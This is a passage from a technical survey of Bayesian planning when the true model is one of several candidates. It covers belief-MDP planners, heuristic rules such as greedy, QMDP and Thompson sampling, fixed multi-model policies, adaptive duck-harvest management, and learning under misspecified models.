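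Asmuth and Littman (2012), in *Learning is planning*, instead use forward search sparse sampling, which keeps upper and lower bounds on the value of every node. At each step of a simulated path, the planner picks the action with the highest upper bound, then the sampled next state with the widest gap between its bounds, weighted by how often that state was sampled. After each path, it updates the bounds from the end of the path back to the root. Their version draws a new candidate from the updated posterior for every simulated transition. With t paths, it needs at most t × d × A² × C² draws to choose an action.

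With enough paths, the planner agrees with full sparse sampling and so comes close to the Bayes-optimal action. In the worst case it needs A^d paths, as in the combination lock, where nothing signals progress until the end. Asmuth and Littman assume that far fewer will do, an assumption they call "theoretically dubious but practically reasonable".

In Hunt the Wumpus, with a depth of 15, the planner scored 0.267 with 500 paths per decision, 0.358 with 1,000 and 0.499 with 5,000, averaged over 1,000 games. The tenfold increase in paths nearly doubled its score, but only brought it about level with the variance bonus of Sorg and colleagues, a simpler rule that scored 0.508 after tuning. Brunskill's offline policy scored 0.656 on a smaller version of the game, which suggests that both methods missed much of the possible reward. Online search is most useful when there are too many visible states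 for an offline solver to cover.

### Neural networks that use or learn a belief

When states or candidates form a continuum, a program can train a neural network on many simulated systems so that it generalises. Bayesian policy optimisation (2018) stays closest to the belief MDP. It calculates the posterior over a finite set of candidates with Bayes' rule and gives it to a policy network together with the state. RL² (2016) does not compute an explicit belief. It gives the whole history to a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step and must learn what to remember.

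VariBAD (Zintgraf et al., 2020) lies between these methods. An encoder network turns the history into the mean and variance of a few latent variables that represent the unknown system. A decoder network is trained to predict transitions and rewards from those variables, which forces the encoder to keep the relevant information. The policy receives the state and the encoder's output, which serves as an approximate belief. For a short list of known candidates, this is unnecessary because the exact update takes one multiplication per candidate. VariBAD is useful only if nobody can write down the candidates or if their likelihoods take too much computation.

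*Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot experiment before it has to act. Its method, RefPlan, starts with a policy that another algorithm learned from the data. While the agent acts, an encoder like VariBAD's updates the agent's belief. RefPlan draws up to 16 possible systems from that belief and simulates many action sequences in each, using the learned policy to propose actions. For each system, it averages the sequences, giving much more weight to those with high predicted reward, and then averages the results across the systems.

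Jeong and colleagues tested RefPlan on three simulated walking and running robots, with five existing algorithms and five datasets for each robot. It raised the original policies' scores by 11.6% on average, compared with 5.3% for LOOP, a planner without an explicit belief. To check whether RefPlan gained only from extra computation, they gave LOOP 16 times as many samples. RefPlan still scored higher in all six comparisons, though the two differences for the hopping robot were within the error bars. The largest gap was 93.6 against 83.2. The advantage could grow when the system changed. On a steep slope absent from the data, one robot's average reward was 2,123 with the original policy, 3,245 with LOOP and 6,238 with RefPlan. All these figures come from only three training runs per setting.

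RefPlan does not plan in the belief MDP, because it holds the belief fixed while it simulates and so gives actions no credit for the information they would provide. Averaging action sequences can also go wrong when different possible systems require opposite actions. If steering left around an obstacle is better in half of them and steering right is better in the other half, the average goes straight ahead. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that a different sampling method may be better in such cases.

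de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, do update the belief during planning. Their planner moves a set of 8 to 32 simulated agents forward together. Each has its own state and approximate belief, and it draws an action, a next state and a reward, and then updates its belief. The planner gives more weight to those that do well, copies them, drops the others, and uses the surviving first actions to train the policy network.

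De Vries and colleagues tested their method on two small tasks, finding the optimum of an unknown function and finding a goal in a grid of cells. In the grid, performance improved when the planner went from 8 simulated agents looking one step ahead to 32 looking four steps ahead, but the test does not separate the effects of the two changes. On function optimisation, more simulated agents made the results slightly worse. They suspect that the noise from a small planner helps the system explore during training. They also compared their method with RL², but the RL² agent learned nothing useful, perhaps because of poor tuning, so the comparison gives little evidence about which approach is better.

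### Language models with an exact belief

Language models can also choose the actions. Usually the model receives a growing text record of actions and observations and has to infer from it what is probably true. In *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026), a separate program updates the belief with Bayes' rule and gives the model the resulting list of probabilities instead of the history. The prompt contains an explanation of the states, actions and rewards, and instructions to answer with the name of the action that has the highest expected immediate reward.

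They tested this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the tiger problem with the usual rewards. The agent has already heard one sound when it makes its first choice. The same language model also played without any belief, and with a belief that it kept in its own words. Each version played 40 games:

| Version | Correct door | Extra listens per game | Average discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
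| Last observation only | 80% | 0 | −12.00 |
| Belief in the model's own words | 80% | 0 | −12.00 |
| Exact belief | 95% | 1.45 | 3.06 |

The first two versions opened a door at once in every game. With the exact belief, the model came close to following its instruction to maximise immediate reward. At a belief of 0.85, opening a door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so even a short-sighted agent prefers to listen, for a reward of −1. Once it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other, opening a door is worth about 6.7, so it opens one. This takes about 1.7 extra listens on average and finds the right door 97% of the time.

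The best policy in these tests waits for a lead of three before opening a door. A lead of two is optimal when the game restarts after each door, but here each game ended with the first door, so listening longer delayed no later games. With the tests' discount factor of 0.95, listening again at a lead of two is worth about 7.2. The best policy takes about 3.2 extra listens on average and finds the right door 99.5% of the time.

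The size of the improvement is uncertain, since the difference between 95% and 80% is six games out of 40. When Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the exact-belief version for their other tests, it chose correctly in only 21 of 25 games (84%) and earned −9.23 on average.

Their other task was a simulated attack on a network of six computers, each of which is either vulnerable or not. In the version they ran, the vulnerabilities never change, so it is a candidate-set problem with 64 candidates. The exact belief did not clearly help. The average reward was −2.80 with the exact belief, 7.87 with a belief written in the model's own words and −5.40 with only the last observation, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The exact belief did make the model's choices more consistent between histories that imply the same posterior. Chattopadhayay and Halder describe an improvement on both tasks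 in their abstract, but their results support it only for the tiger problem.

They planned to compare the system with two classical planners that use the same belief, but ran out of budget first. That comparison matters more than the one with other prompts. A table of 64 probabilities shows the model what is likely but not which computer to scan next, and an instruction to maximise immediate reward gives it no reason to scan at all. When there are only a few known candidates, a program that can update the belief exactly can usually also compute a good action from it.

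## Simpler rules that use the posterior without planning over it

An agent that updates its belief exactly can choose actions without planning over its future beliefs, and many practitioners use a rule that turns the current belief directly into an action. Most such rules need little more computation than solving each candidate model as an ordinary MDP, but each leaves out part of the problem.

### Six rules

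An agent can take the action that is best under the candidate with the highest posterior probability. This rule ignores every other candidate, however probable they are together and however harmful a mistake would be. The choice can also depend on how the agent groups the candidates. In the invented finch forecasts, the four experts are tied with a probability of 0.25 each, and Experts 1 and 4 agree about nesting boxes. If the manager merged those two into one candidate with a probability of 0.5, the rule would follow that candidate, although the evidence would be the same.

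A greedy, or myopic, agent takes the action with the highest immediate expected reward, Σ_m b(m) r_m(s,a). The agent ignores the action's effect on the visible state and any information it would gain from taking the action.

A belief-frozen agent averages the candidates' rewards and transition probabilities under its current belief, solves the resulting MDP, and takes the first action of the solution. After observing the outcome, it updates its belief and repeats the process. Ecologists call this passive adaptive management, and reinforcement learning researchers call the averaged problem the mean MDP. The agent accounts for changes in the visible state, but it plans as if it would never learn anything more.

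QMDP makes the opposite assumption, that the agent will learn the true candidate immediately after its next action. Let V_m be the optimal value when the agent knows that candidate m is true, and let

Q_m(s,a) = r_m(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} P_m(s'|s,a) V_m(s').

QMDP takes the action with the largest Σ_m b(m) Q_m(s,a). This sum values each action as if the true model will be known right afterward, whichever action is taken, so actions get no credit for the information they provide.

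In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent draws one candidate model at random with the probabilities in its belief, takes the best action for that model, updates its belief and draws again. It explores without planning to, because it sometimes draws an unlikely candidate. But it ignores the number of decisions left, so with the same belief it is as likely to experiment on the last decision as on the first.

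Finally, the agent can choose one fixed policy before it starts and never update its belief. The policy may depend on the visible state and the time, and the agent uses the prior only to weight the candidate models when choosing the policy. Most work on multi-model MDPs aims to find such a policy.

### The rules on the running example

Suppose the agent has two decisions left and assigns probability 0.6 to model 1. The Bayes-optimal plan is to try the risky action, then repeat it after a success or play safe after a failure. This plan has an expected value of 1.224.

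The greedy agent compares 0.56 for the risky action with 0.6 for the safe one and plays safe. It learns nothing, so it plays safe again and earns 1.2. The belief-frozen agent expects the risky action to yield 0.56 every time, so it also plays safe twice. The QMDP agent values the last decision at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72, because it assumes it will know the model by then. It therefore values the safe action at 0.6 + 0.72 = 1.32 and the risky one at 0.56 + 0.72 = 1.28. It plays safe both times and earns 1.2, not the 1.32 it expected. The best fixed policy is also to play safe twice.

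Thompson sampling takes the risky action first with probability 0.6, so its first decision earns 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.576 on average. Its second decision depends on what happened:

- After a success, the belief is 6/7, and the agent earns 6/7 × 0.714 + 1/7 × 0.6 = 0.698.
- After a failure, the belief is 3/11, and the agent earns 3/11 × 0.364 + 8/11 × 0.6 = 0.536.
- After a safe action, the belief is still 0.6, and the agent earns 0.576.

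The risky action therefore leads to 0.56 × 0.698 + 0.44 × 0.536 = 0.626 on the second decision. The total is 0.576 + 0.6 × 0.626 + 0.4 × 0.576 = 1.182, less than the agent would earn by never experimenting.

| Rule | Two decisions left | Three decisions left |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal plan | 1.224 | 1.894 |
| Likeliest model | 1.224 | 1.888 |
| Greedy | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Belief-frozen | 1.2 | 1.8 |
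| QMDP | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Best fixed policy | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.182 | 1.808 |

Acting on the most likely model happens to give the optimal plan here. The rule takes the risky action whenever b is above 0.5, regardless of the horizon and however small the possible gain. If the safe action's reward were 0.75 instead of 0.6, the best plan would be to play safe twice, for a total of 1.5. The rule would still start with the risky action, because its expected reward under model 1 is 0.8, and the expected total would be only about 1.29.

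Thompson sampling overtakes the greedy rule once there are three decisions. Compared with knowing the model, it loses 0.2 when model 1 is true and it draws model 2, and 0.4 when model 2 is true and it draws model 1. At belief b, its expected loss is therefore 0.6 × b(1−b) per decision, which is 0.144 at b = 0.6 and shrinks towards zero as b approaches 0 or 1. The greedy agent loses 0.2 on every decision if model 1 is true, so its expected loss stays at 0.12 per decision.

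### Where the rules come apart

The greedy, belief-frozen and QMDP rules agree in this example because it has only one visible state. In the finch problem, actions also change the state. With two decisions left, a Low population and equal priors, a greedy manager does nothing, which is worth 4, because boxes cost 5 now and bring no reward until next year. The belief-frozen and QMDP rules put up boxes, which is optimal and worth 5. Thompson sampling puts up boxes only if it draws Expert 2 or 3, so it earns 4.5 on average.

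QMDP goes wrong when the agent can postpone its decision. In the tiger problem, suppose the game ends when the agent opens a door and γ is 0.95. QMDP values listening at −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5, because it assumes the agent will know where the tiger is afterwards. The agent therefore opens a door only when doing so is worth more than 8.5. This requires a belief of about 0.986 that the tiger is behind the other door, which takes three more sounds from that side than from the opposite side. The optimal policy in this example also waits for a lead of three sounds.

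If the agent can also wait, for a reward of −0.5 and no information, QMDP values waiting at −0.5 + 9.5 = 9, more than listening. Waiting leaves the belief unchanged, so the agent waits forever, for a total discounted reward of −10. Without the waiting action, it listened only because listening was the least penalized way to put off the choice.

The belief-frozen rule errs in the other direction. Without the waiting action, it starts by listening, since listening forever is worth −20 and opening a door at even odds is worth −45 on average. After one sound, opening a door is worth −6.5. The agent expects further sounds to leave its belief unchanged, so it opens the door and is wrong 15% of the time.

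### One policy for every candidate

Denton (2023) calls finding the best fixed policy the weighted value problem, in which the weights are the prior probabilities of the models. The problem is NP-hard. A program cannot simply work backwards from the end, because the best action in a state depends on how likely each model is when the system is in that state. That likelihood depends on the policy's earlier actions, and the best earlier actions depend in turn on the later ones.

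Kwon and colleagues note that the best memoryless policy earns at least 1/M of the Bayes-optimal value. The Bayes-optimal value is at most Σ_m b(m) V_m, the most an agent could earn on average if it knew the true candidate. At least one of these M terms is at least 1/M of the sum. If rewards are never negative, an agent that always follows that candidate's optimal policy earns at least that term.

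The guarantee is weak, but in general it cannot be much stronger. Suppose a machine has four buttons, and under each of four equally likely candidate models a different button gives a reward of 1 on every press while the others give 0. Any fixed sequence of 50 presses earns 12.5 on average. An agent that remembers which buttons failed wastes 1.5 presses on average and earns 48.5. The gap grows linearly with the number of presses. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (Su and Petrik) proves that for some problems every fixed policy has regret that grows linearly.

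Fixed policies often do much better than this bound. In her doctoral thesis, Steimle compared the best fixed policies with the best history-dependent ones on small, randomly generated problems and found at most small differences. She also found that the policy for the averaged model is often near-optimal when the candidates are close to their average, and that weighting the candidates separately helps more when they are further apart. Random problems may understate the value of learning because they aren't designed to include an action worth trying for its information.

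The case study by Steimle and colleagues covers blood pressure and cholesterol treatment for people with type 2 diabetes. It assigns weights to two conflicting risk calculators and produces one protocol, which is no harder to follow than one based on either calculator alone. Because the protocol never updates the weights, any improvement over trusting one calculator comes from hedging between them, not from learning which one suits the patient.

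Their approximate method, weight-select-update, works backwards through time. In each state it picks the action with the highest value averaged over the candidates, using the prior weights throughout. Su and Petrik point out that this ignores evidence, because reaching a state makes some candidates more likely. In the finch example, suppose the population is Low in the first year and the policy puts up boxes. If the population is High in the second year, the four experts should have weights of 0.15, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.15, but weight-select-update still gives each 0.25.

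Su and Petrik's algorithm, CADP, corrects the weights. It starts with any policy and computes the probability of each combination of candidate and state at each time under that policy. It then works backwards in time, using these probabilities as weights to choose new actions, and repeats both steps until the policy stops improving. No round can make the policy worse. The algorithm may stop at a policy that can't be improved by changing the action in any single state, even though changing the actions in two states together would improve it.

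They tested the methods on problems with 50 to 1,000 candidates. The table gives average total rewards, and the HIV figures are in thousands.

| Problem | CADP | Weight-select-update | Averaged model | Thompson sampling | Knowing the true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swimming | 204 | 203 | 201 | 167 | 210 |
| Pest control, 1,000 candidates | −361 | −542 | −704 | −1,761 | −168 |
| Pest control, 100 candidates | −1,067 | −1,915 | −2,147 | −2,857 | −882 |
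| Inventory | 323 | 323 | 323 | 327 | 332 |
| HIV treatment | 42 | 42 | 42 | −1 | 53 |

Thompson sampling learns as it goes, yet it beat the fixed policies only on the inventory problem. The discount factors were 0.9 or 0.95, so rewards after the first few dozen decisions hardly counted, and the agent had little time to make up the reward it lost by exploring. In the river problem, even perfect knowledge of the model would add only 3% to CADP's reward. The results leave open whether learning would help in the other problems, because Su and Petrik did not have the Bayes-optimal values to compare against. QMDP scored 190 on the river problem and 40 on HIV, and it did not finish the other three within 15 hours. The timeouts are probably due to the general POMDP software that Su and Petrik used, since QMDP itself only requires solving one ordinary MDP per candidate.

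### When greed is optimal

Dorian Feldman proved in 1962 that the greedy rule is optimal in one classic problem. An agent has two actions, or arms, and knows that one succeeds with probability p and the other with probability q, but not which is which. For any number of trials, the best policy is always to choose the arm that is more likely to be the better one.

The reason is easiest to see when p and q add up to one. Suppose the safe action in the running example is replaced with a second risky action, which succeeds with probability 0.2 under model 1 and 0.8 under model 2. A success with one arm is then exactly as strong evidence as a failure with the other, so the arms are equally informative. At b = 0.6, their expected rewards are 0.56 and 0.44. Whichever arm the agent tries, its belief moves to 6/7 with probability 0.56 and to 3/11 with probability 0.44, and the expected value of its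 next decision is 0.68. It should therefore choose the arm with the higher immediate reward, 0.56. Feldman's theorem also covers pairs such as 0.9 and 0.6, where the arms are not equally informative.

Having two arms and two hypotheses does not guarantee that a greedy agent learns which model is true. The original running example has both, but pulling its safe arm gives no information about the model, so a greedy agent that starts with a belief below 2/3 keeps pulling it and never learns.

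### A price that teaches the seller nothing

A greedy seller can also start out learning and then stop. Take the two demand curves from Harrison and colleagues' example, 1.4 − 0.9p and 0.8 − 0.3p. If b is the seller's belief in the first curve, the price with the highest expected revenue is

p = (0.8 + 0.6b) / (0.6 + 1.2b).

At b = 1/3 this price is exactly 1, where the curves cross, so the belief and the price stop moving.

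A seller who starts with even odds charges about 0.92 and learns from the first customers. But as the belief falls towards 1/3, the price rises towards 1 and the seller learns less from each customer. No single outcome can push the belief below 1/3, so in the long run it settles at either 1/3 or 1, the only points in that range where it stops moving. Since the expected belief stays at 0.5, the probability x of settling at 1 must satisfy x + (1 − x)/3 = 0.5, which gives x = 1/4.

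The seller therefore gets stuck three times out of four. This always happens if the second curve is true, because the belief cannot converge to certainty in a false model, and it happens half the time if the first curve is true. Under the second curve, the best price is 1.33, which earns 0.533 per customer against 0.5 at a price of 1, so the seller permanently loses about 6% of the possible revenue. If the first curve is true, a stuck seller loses about 8%.

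Unlike McLennan's optimal seller, the greedy seller can stop learning even when later sales count as much as earlier ones. Harrison and colleagues fix this by using the greedy price unless it is too close to the uninformative one, in which case they move it away. Under one further assumption, the rule's total expected loss, compared with a seller who knows the demand curve, stays below a constant however many customers arrive.

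Moving the price costs little in this example. Suppose the second curve is true, and the stuck seller temporarily charges 0.9 instead of 1. Each customer then brings in 0.023 less revenue and adds about 0.0073 nats of evidence. Gathering 3 nats takes about 410 customers and costs about 9.5 in revenue. Charging the correct price afterwards recovers that within about 290 more customers.

### What the frozen belief costs

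Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, measured the effect of freezing the belief in a simulated assistance task. A program proposes changes to a design, and a simulated user accepts or rejects each one. The user rejects changes that they don't value enough or that are too large to check easily.

In the smaller of the paper's two tasks, the user privately prefers one of two goals, and the assistant may make two proposals. It can propose a goal at once. The user will probably accept, since the preferred goal is worth 5 and the other 4, but the assistant then learns little about which goal the user prefers. The assistant can instead start by proposing a small step towards one goal, which is worth 1 if the user prefers that goal and −3 if not. With the paper's settings, the user accepts a step towards the preferred goal with probability of about 0.62 and a step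 towards the other goal with probability of about 0.03. If the assistant initially considers both goals equally likely, an acceptance raises its belief that the user prefers the goal it stepped towards to about 0.95, and a rejection lowers it to about 0.28.

They ran 200 simulations of each method:

| Assistant | Starts with a small step | Reaches the preferred goal | Average final value |
|---|---|---|---|
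| Looks one step ahead | never | 55.0% | 4.53 |
| Looks two steps ahead with a frozen belief | never | 55.5% | 4.54 |
| Looks two steps ahead and updates the belief | always | 81.5% | 4.73 |
| Knows the user's preference | never | 99.5% | 4.98 |

The two assistants that look two steps ahead differ only in whether they anticipate the belief update. Looking further ahead with a frozen belief gained nothing, while anticipating the update raised the success rate by 26 percentage points. The gain in value was only about 4%, because the wrong goal is worth nearly as much as the right one. Zhu and colleagues also designed the task so that the small step is the only good way to learn, which favours a planner that anticipates learning.

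Their larger task has four branches and five proposals. When large changes were hard for the user to check, the updating planner reached the preferred goal in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for the better of two one-step planners. When changes were easier to check, it did no better than the one-step planners and sometimes did worse. They did not run the belief-frozen planner on this task, so part of the gain may come from looking further ahead.

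Another remedy keeps the belief fixed during planning and changes the reward. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) repeatedly solves the mean MDP, but for actions with uncertain results it puts less weight on the estimated reward and more on the uncertainty. Adding a bonus to the reward would leave an unreliable estimate at full weight. Ma and Lee prove that the method's long-run regret is close to the lowest possible for priors under which uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n observations. The proof does not cover a short list of candidate models, where informative actions shrink the uncertainty exponentially.

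### Thirty years of duck seasons

The United States has used weighted alternative models to set duck-hunting rules since 1995. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) describes the yearly cycle. The Service computes whether a closed, restrictive, moderate or liberal season is best for the current number of ducks, the state of their habitat and the current model weights. For mallards, the aim is to maximise the total harvest over the long term. Each model then predicts the next breeding population, and after the survey the Service raises the weights of models that predicted well and lowers the others. This is passive adaptive management, because the Service treats the weights as fixed when it chooses a season and updates them afterwards.

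The models for midcontinent mallards combined answers to two disputed questions. One is whether hunting deaths add to natural deaths or partly replace them, since ducks that escape hunters may die of something else. The other is whether reproduction falls strongly or only weakly as population density rises. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2006) gave 91% of the weight to weak density dependence and 58% to additive hunting deaths. A year later, the Service put these weights at 90% and 60% and called the evidence on additive mortality equivocal.

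This learning is slow. If the two views on mortality had equal weight in 1995, a weight of 60% in 2007 means that about twelve years of data provided 0.4 nats of evidence. At that rate, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take more than 70 further years. The likely reason is that hunting explains only a small part of the yearly changes in duck numbers. According to Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, habitat, and above all water on the prairies, affects duck numbers far more than present harvests do. Hunters kill about 11% of adult male mallards in the middle of the continent in a liberal season, and the effect of those deaths is hard to detect amid the variation between wet and dry years.

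The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service last updated these mallard weights in 2019. The pandemic prevented the 2020 and 2021 surveys, and by the 2024 season the Service had replaced the separate models with a single population model. That model estimates the effect of hunting on survival and the strength of density dependence as continuous quantities, each with a margin of uncertainty. The Service's plans for the 2025 season still used model weights for black ducks, scaup and eastern mallards. In August 2026 the Department of the Interior's *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026) announced that memoranda would replace the annual rulemaking, but the yearly evaluation of biological data would continue.

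An active version of the programme would sometimes choose a season because it separates the models, for example by alternating restrictive and liberal years. The gain depends on whether the results would change later seasons. The liberal season was the best choice for 2024 and 2025 in all four of the country's flyways, the regions that follow the ducks' migration routes, and Ducks Unlimited expects the same recommendation for 2027–28. If a liberal season is best under every plausible model at present duck numbers, a restrictive season would reduce the harvest without improving later decisions. Experiments would be more useful if the population fell to a level where the best season differs between models, but a restrictive or closed season might then already be the best choice for the ducks themselves.

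## When the prior or the candidate set is wrong

Twelve years of surveys barely changed the weights on the mallard models. Better data would have shown which model predicted best, but not whether any of them was right. Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another, and their probabilities sum to one even if all of them are false.

### The posterior settles on the nearest candidate

Suppose the true transition probabilities P* match none of the candidates. Let σ(s,a) be the fraction of steps on which the agent has been in state s and taken action a. The distance from the truth to candidate m is

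K(m) = Σ_{s,a} σ(s,a) Σ_{s'} P*(s'|s,a) log [P*(s'|s,a) / P_m(s'|s,a)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations that the agent's policy produces. After t steps, the odds of candidate 1 against candidate 2 are roughly the prior odds times exp(−t[K(1) − K(2)]). *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) proves that, in repeated decisions without a changing visible state, the posterior concentrates on candidates whose divergence is close to the smallest, whether or not the agent's behaviour settles down.

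The candidate models in Li and Denton's *Multi-model Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* come from four studies of men under surveillance for prostate cancer. A new patient may match none of them, but Li and Denton describe it as reassuring that the belief will still give more weight to the model that better explains his test results. However, acting on the model that fits best does not always lead to the best decisions.

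In the two-action example, suppose the risky action succeeds with probability 0.55, not 0.8 as in model 1 or 0.2 as in model 2. The true distribution is 0.159 nats from model 1 and 0.297 from model 2, so an agent that keeps taking the risky action becomes certain of model 1 and earns 0.55 per decision. If it had believed model 2, which fits worse, it would have taken the safe action and earned 0.6. The same happens for any true success rate between 0.5 and 0.6.

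Patience makes this error more likely, although it reduced the chance of a permanent mistake when the candidate set was correct. Starting from b = 0.6, the optimal agent with γ = 0.9 gives up on the risky action once failures lead successes by one. At a true success rate of 0.55, this happens with probability 0.45/0.55, or about 82%, and the agent ends up with the better action for the wrong reason. With γ = 0.99, it waits for a lead of three, which happens with probability of only about 55%, so it takes the worse action forever about 45% of the time.

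If the true rate is exactly 0.5, the two models are equally far from it and the belief never settles. It drifts between near-certainty in one model and near-certainty in the other as the number of successes minus failures rises and falls.

### A seller who never settles

Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, showed that the agent's actions can keep changing forever as well. Nyarko's agent is a monopolist with a false model of demand. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study a version in which sales at price p average 42 − 4p and the seller can charge 2 or 10. A version with two candidates, A (40 − 3p) and B (37 − 3.5p), shows the mechanism:

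| | Average sales at price 2 | Average sales at price 10 | Price with higher revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| True demand | 34 | 2 | 2 |
| Candidate A | 34 | 10 | 10 |
| Candidate B | 30 | 2 | 2 |

Candidate A is exactly right at a price of 2 but leads a seller who believes it to charge 10, while candidate B is exactly right at 10 but leads a seller who believes it to charge 2. Charging either price therefore produces evidence for the candidate that leads the seller to charge the other.

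If the random variation in sales has a variance of one, charging 10 for a period shifts the log-odds towards B by 32 nats on average, and charging 2 shifts them towards A by 8. These shifts must balance in the long run, so the seller charges 10 in one period out of five. Average revenue is 58.4, whereas a seller with candidate B alone would always charge 2 and earn 68.

Esponda and Pouzo give the seller a continuous range of candidates, with intercepts from 33 to 40 and slopes from 3 to 3.5. No single price is a steady state with this wider set either. In a steady state, which they call a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent's behaviour is optimal given its belief, and the belief gives weight only to the candidates nearest to the truth under the data that this behaviour generates. In the only such equilibrium, the seller believes that demand is 40 − (10/3)p, which makes both prices look equally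 profitable, and charges 10 in one period out of 36. The wider set reduces the loss to about 2% of revenue.

Esponda and colleagues showed that in examples like Nyarko's, the share of time spent on each action can converge even though the actions do not. They also built a case with three actions in which even the shares keep changing. Doing mostly the first action leads the agent to prefer the second, doing mostly the second leads it to prefer the third, and doing mostly the third leads it back to the first. The agent stays with each action for longer and longer before switching.

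*Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) works out all the possible long-run outcomes when there are exactly two candidates and both are wrong. In one of its examples, a short-sighted agent's belief converges but a sufficiently patient agent's does not. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) proves that behaviour can settle only on an action that is optimal under every model nearest the truth, not just under some mixture of them. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) analysed the case where actions and states are continuous and a single number summarises the belief, which makes convergence easier to guarantee.

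### Steady states when actions change the state

The seller's price in these examples affects only the current period. In *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, Esponda and Pouzo (2015) extended the definition to MDPs. The weights σ(s,a) are now the long-run frequencies of states and actions under the policy, and the policy must be optimal for the average of the nearest candidates. They proved that such an equilibrium exists under mild conditions, one of which, for a finite list, is that every candidate allows every transition that can really happen.

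In one of their examples, a sale today makes a sale tomorrow more likely, but the seller believes that only the price matters. Suppose the prices are 1 and 1.5, with these chances of a sale:

| | Price 1 | Price 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| After a sale | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| After no sale | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In equilibrium the seller charges each price half the time. The observed sales rates are then 0.6 and 0.4, so both prices appear to earn 0.6 per period. Always charging 1 would earn 0.667, because more sales now lead to more sales later. The misled seller can also charge the lower price too often. If the higher price is 1.4, the misled seller always charges 1, whereas an informed seller with a discount factor below about 0.42 would charge 1.4 after each sale.

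This seller considers every possible pair of sales rates, so adding more candidates of the same kind would not help. The state leaves out whether there was a sale in the last period, which matters.

Esponda and Pouzo also found that their steady states, in which the belief is fixed, describe a learning agent only if it is impatient enough or believes it has nothing left to learn. Suppose a corridor has two doors. Only the first opens under candidate 1, only the second opens under candidate 2, and the agent considers the candidates equally likely. If it plans with the averaged model, it gives each door a 1/2 chance of opening and expects to get through both a quarter of the time, though it never can under either candidate. An agent that anticipates what it will learn at the first door therefore gives the plan a lower value. Ghosh (2024), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian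 Learning*, derived an upper bound on the loss from misspecification for the same kind of steady state.

### Candidates with slightly wrong numbers

Candidate models usually come from limited data, so even the right candidate will have somewhat wrong probabilities. Brunskill bounded the resulting error in the optimal values. Let P̂_m be the estimate of candidate m, and let b and b̂ be the beliefs that an agent would reach from the same history with the true and the estimated numbers. Then

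|Q − Q̂| ≤ [γ Vmax / (1−γ)] × max Σ_{s'} | Σ_m b(m) P_m(s'|s,a) − Σ_m b̂(m) P̂_m(s'|s,a) |,

where Q and Q̂ are the optimal values of taking an action in the true and the estimated problem, Vmax is the largest possible value, and the maximum is over states, actions and pairs of beliefs. If the estimates are perfect, the two beliefs stay equal and the bound is zero.

The belief b̂, computed from estimated probabilities, can drift far from b, the belief computed from the true ones. In Brunskill's illustration, one outcome has probability 0.53 in world 1 and 0.47 in world 2, but the estimates are 0.51 and 0.49. Each observation then shifts the log-odds by only a third as much as it should. Starting from even odds, if observations favoring world 1 outnumber those favoring world 2 by 50, the belief in world 1 should be 99.8%, but the estimates give 88%.

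A larger error can make the agent settle on the wrong world. Suppose the estimate for world 1 is 0.60 and the one for world 2 is exactly right at 0.47. The true value in world 1 is 0.53, which is closer to 0.47 than to 0.60, so an agent in world 1 will become certain that it is in world 2. The two beliefs are then at opposite corners, and the sum in the bound is 0.12 even for worlds this similar. With γ = 0.9, the bound on the error is 1.08 Vmax, which rules out nothing.

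Comparing one plan under the true and the estimated version of each candidate avoids this problem, because the plan responds to the same histories in both. If every estimated next-state distribution is within η of the true one in total variation distance, the plan's expected value changes by at most γηVmax/(1−γ). Planning with the estimates therefore loses at most twice that amount, if value is measured from the start and the prior is shared. For γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 3.6% of Vmax when η = 0.002 and at most 36% when η = 0.02, so this guarantee also needs accurate estimates or short horizons. But in Brunskill's early tests on a simulated machine-maintenance problem, the Bayes-optimal policy with slightly wrong numbers still did at least as well as the variance bonus of Sorg and colleagues.

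### Wider sets and an alarm

The obvious remedy is to add more candidate models. If the candidates in the two-action example were success rates of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, a true rate of 0.55 would lie midway between two of them instead of far from both of the original models. But each extra candidate adds a dimension to the belief and takes more data to rule out.

Pascal, Akian and colleagues, in *A Universal 2-state n-action Adaptive Management Solver*, looked for the shortest list that could still lead to every possible decision. A problem with two states and n actions has only n² policies that depend on the state alone, so at most n² candidates are enough to represent each policy that could be optimal. Their method works as follows:

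1. Draw many sets of transition probabilities at random.
2. Solve each one as an ordinary MDP and group the sets by their optimal policy.
3. Average the probabilities within each group to get one candidate per policy.
4. Plan over beliefs about these candidates with a point-based solver.

They found that about 30 draws per policy were enough. The method needs no expert forecasts, which removes one source of bias but also leaves out whatever the experts know.

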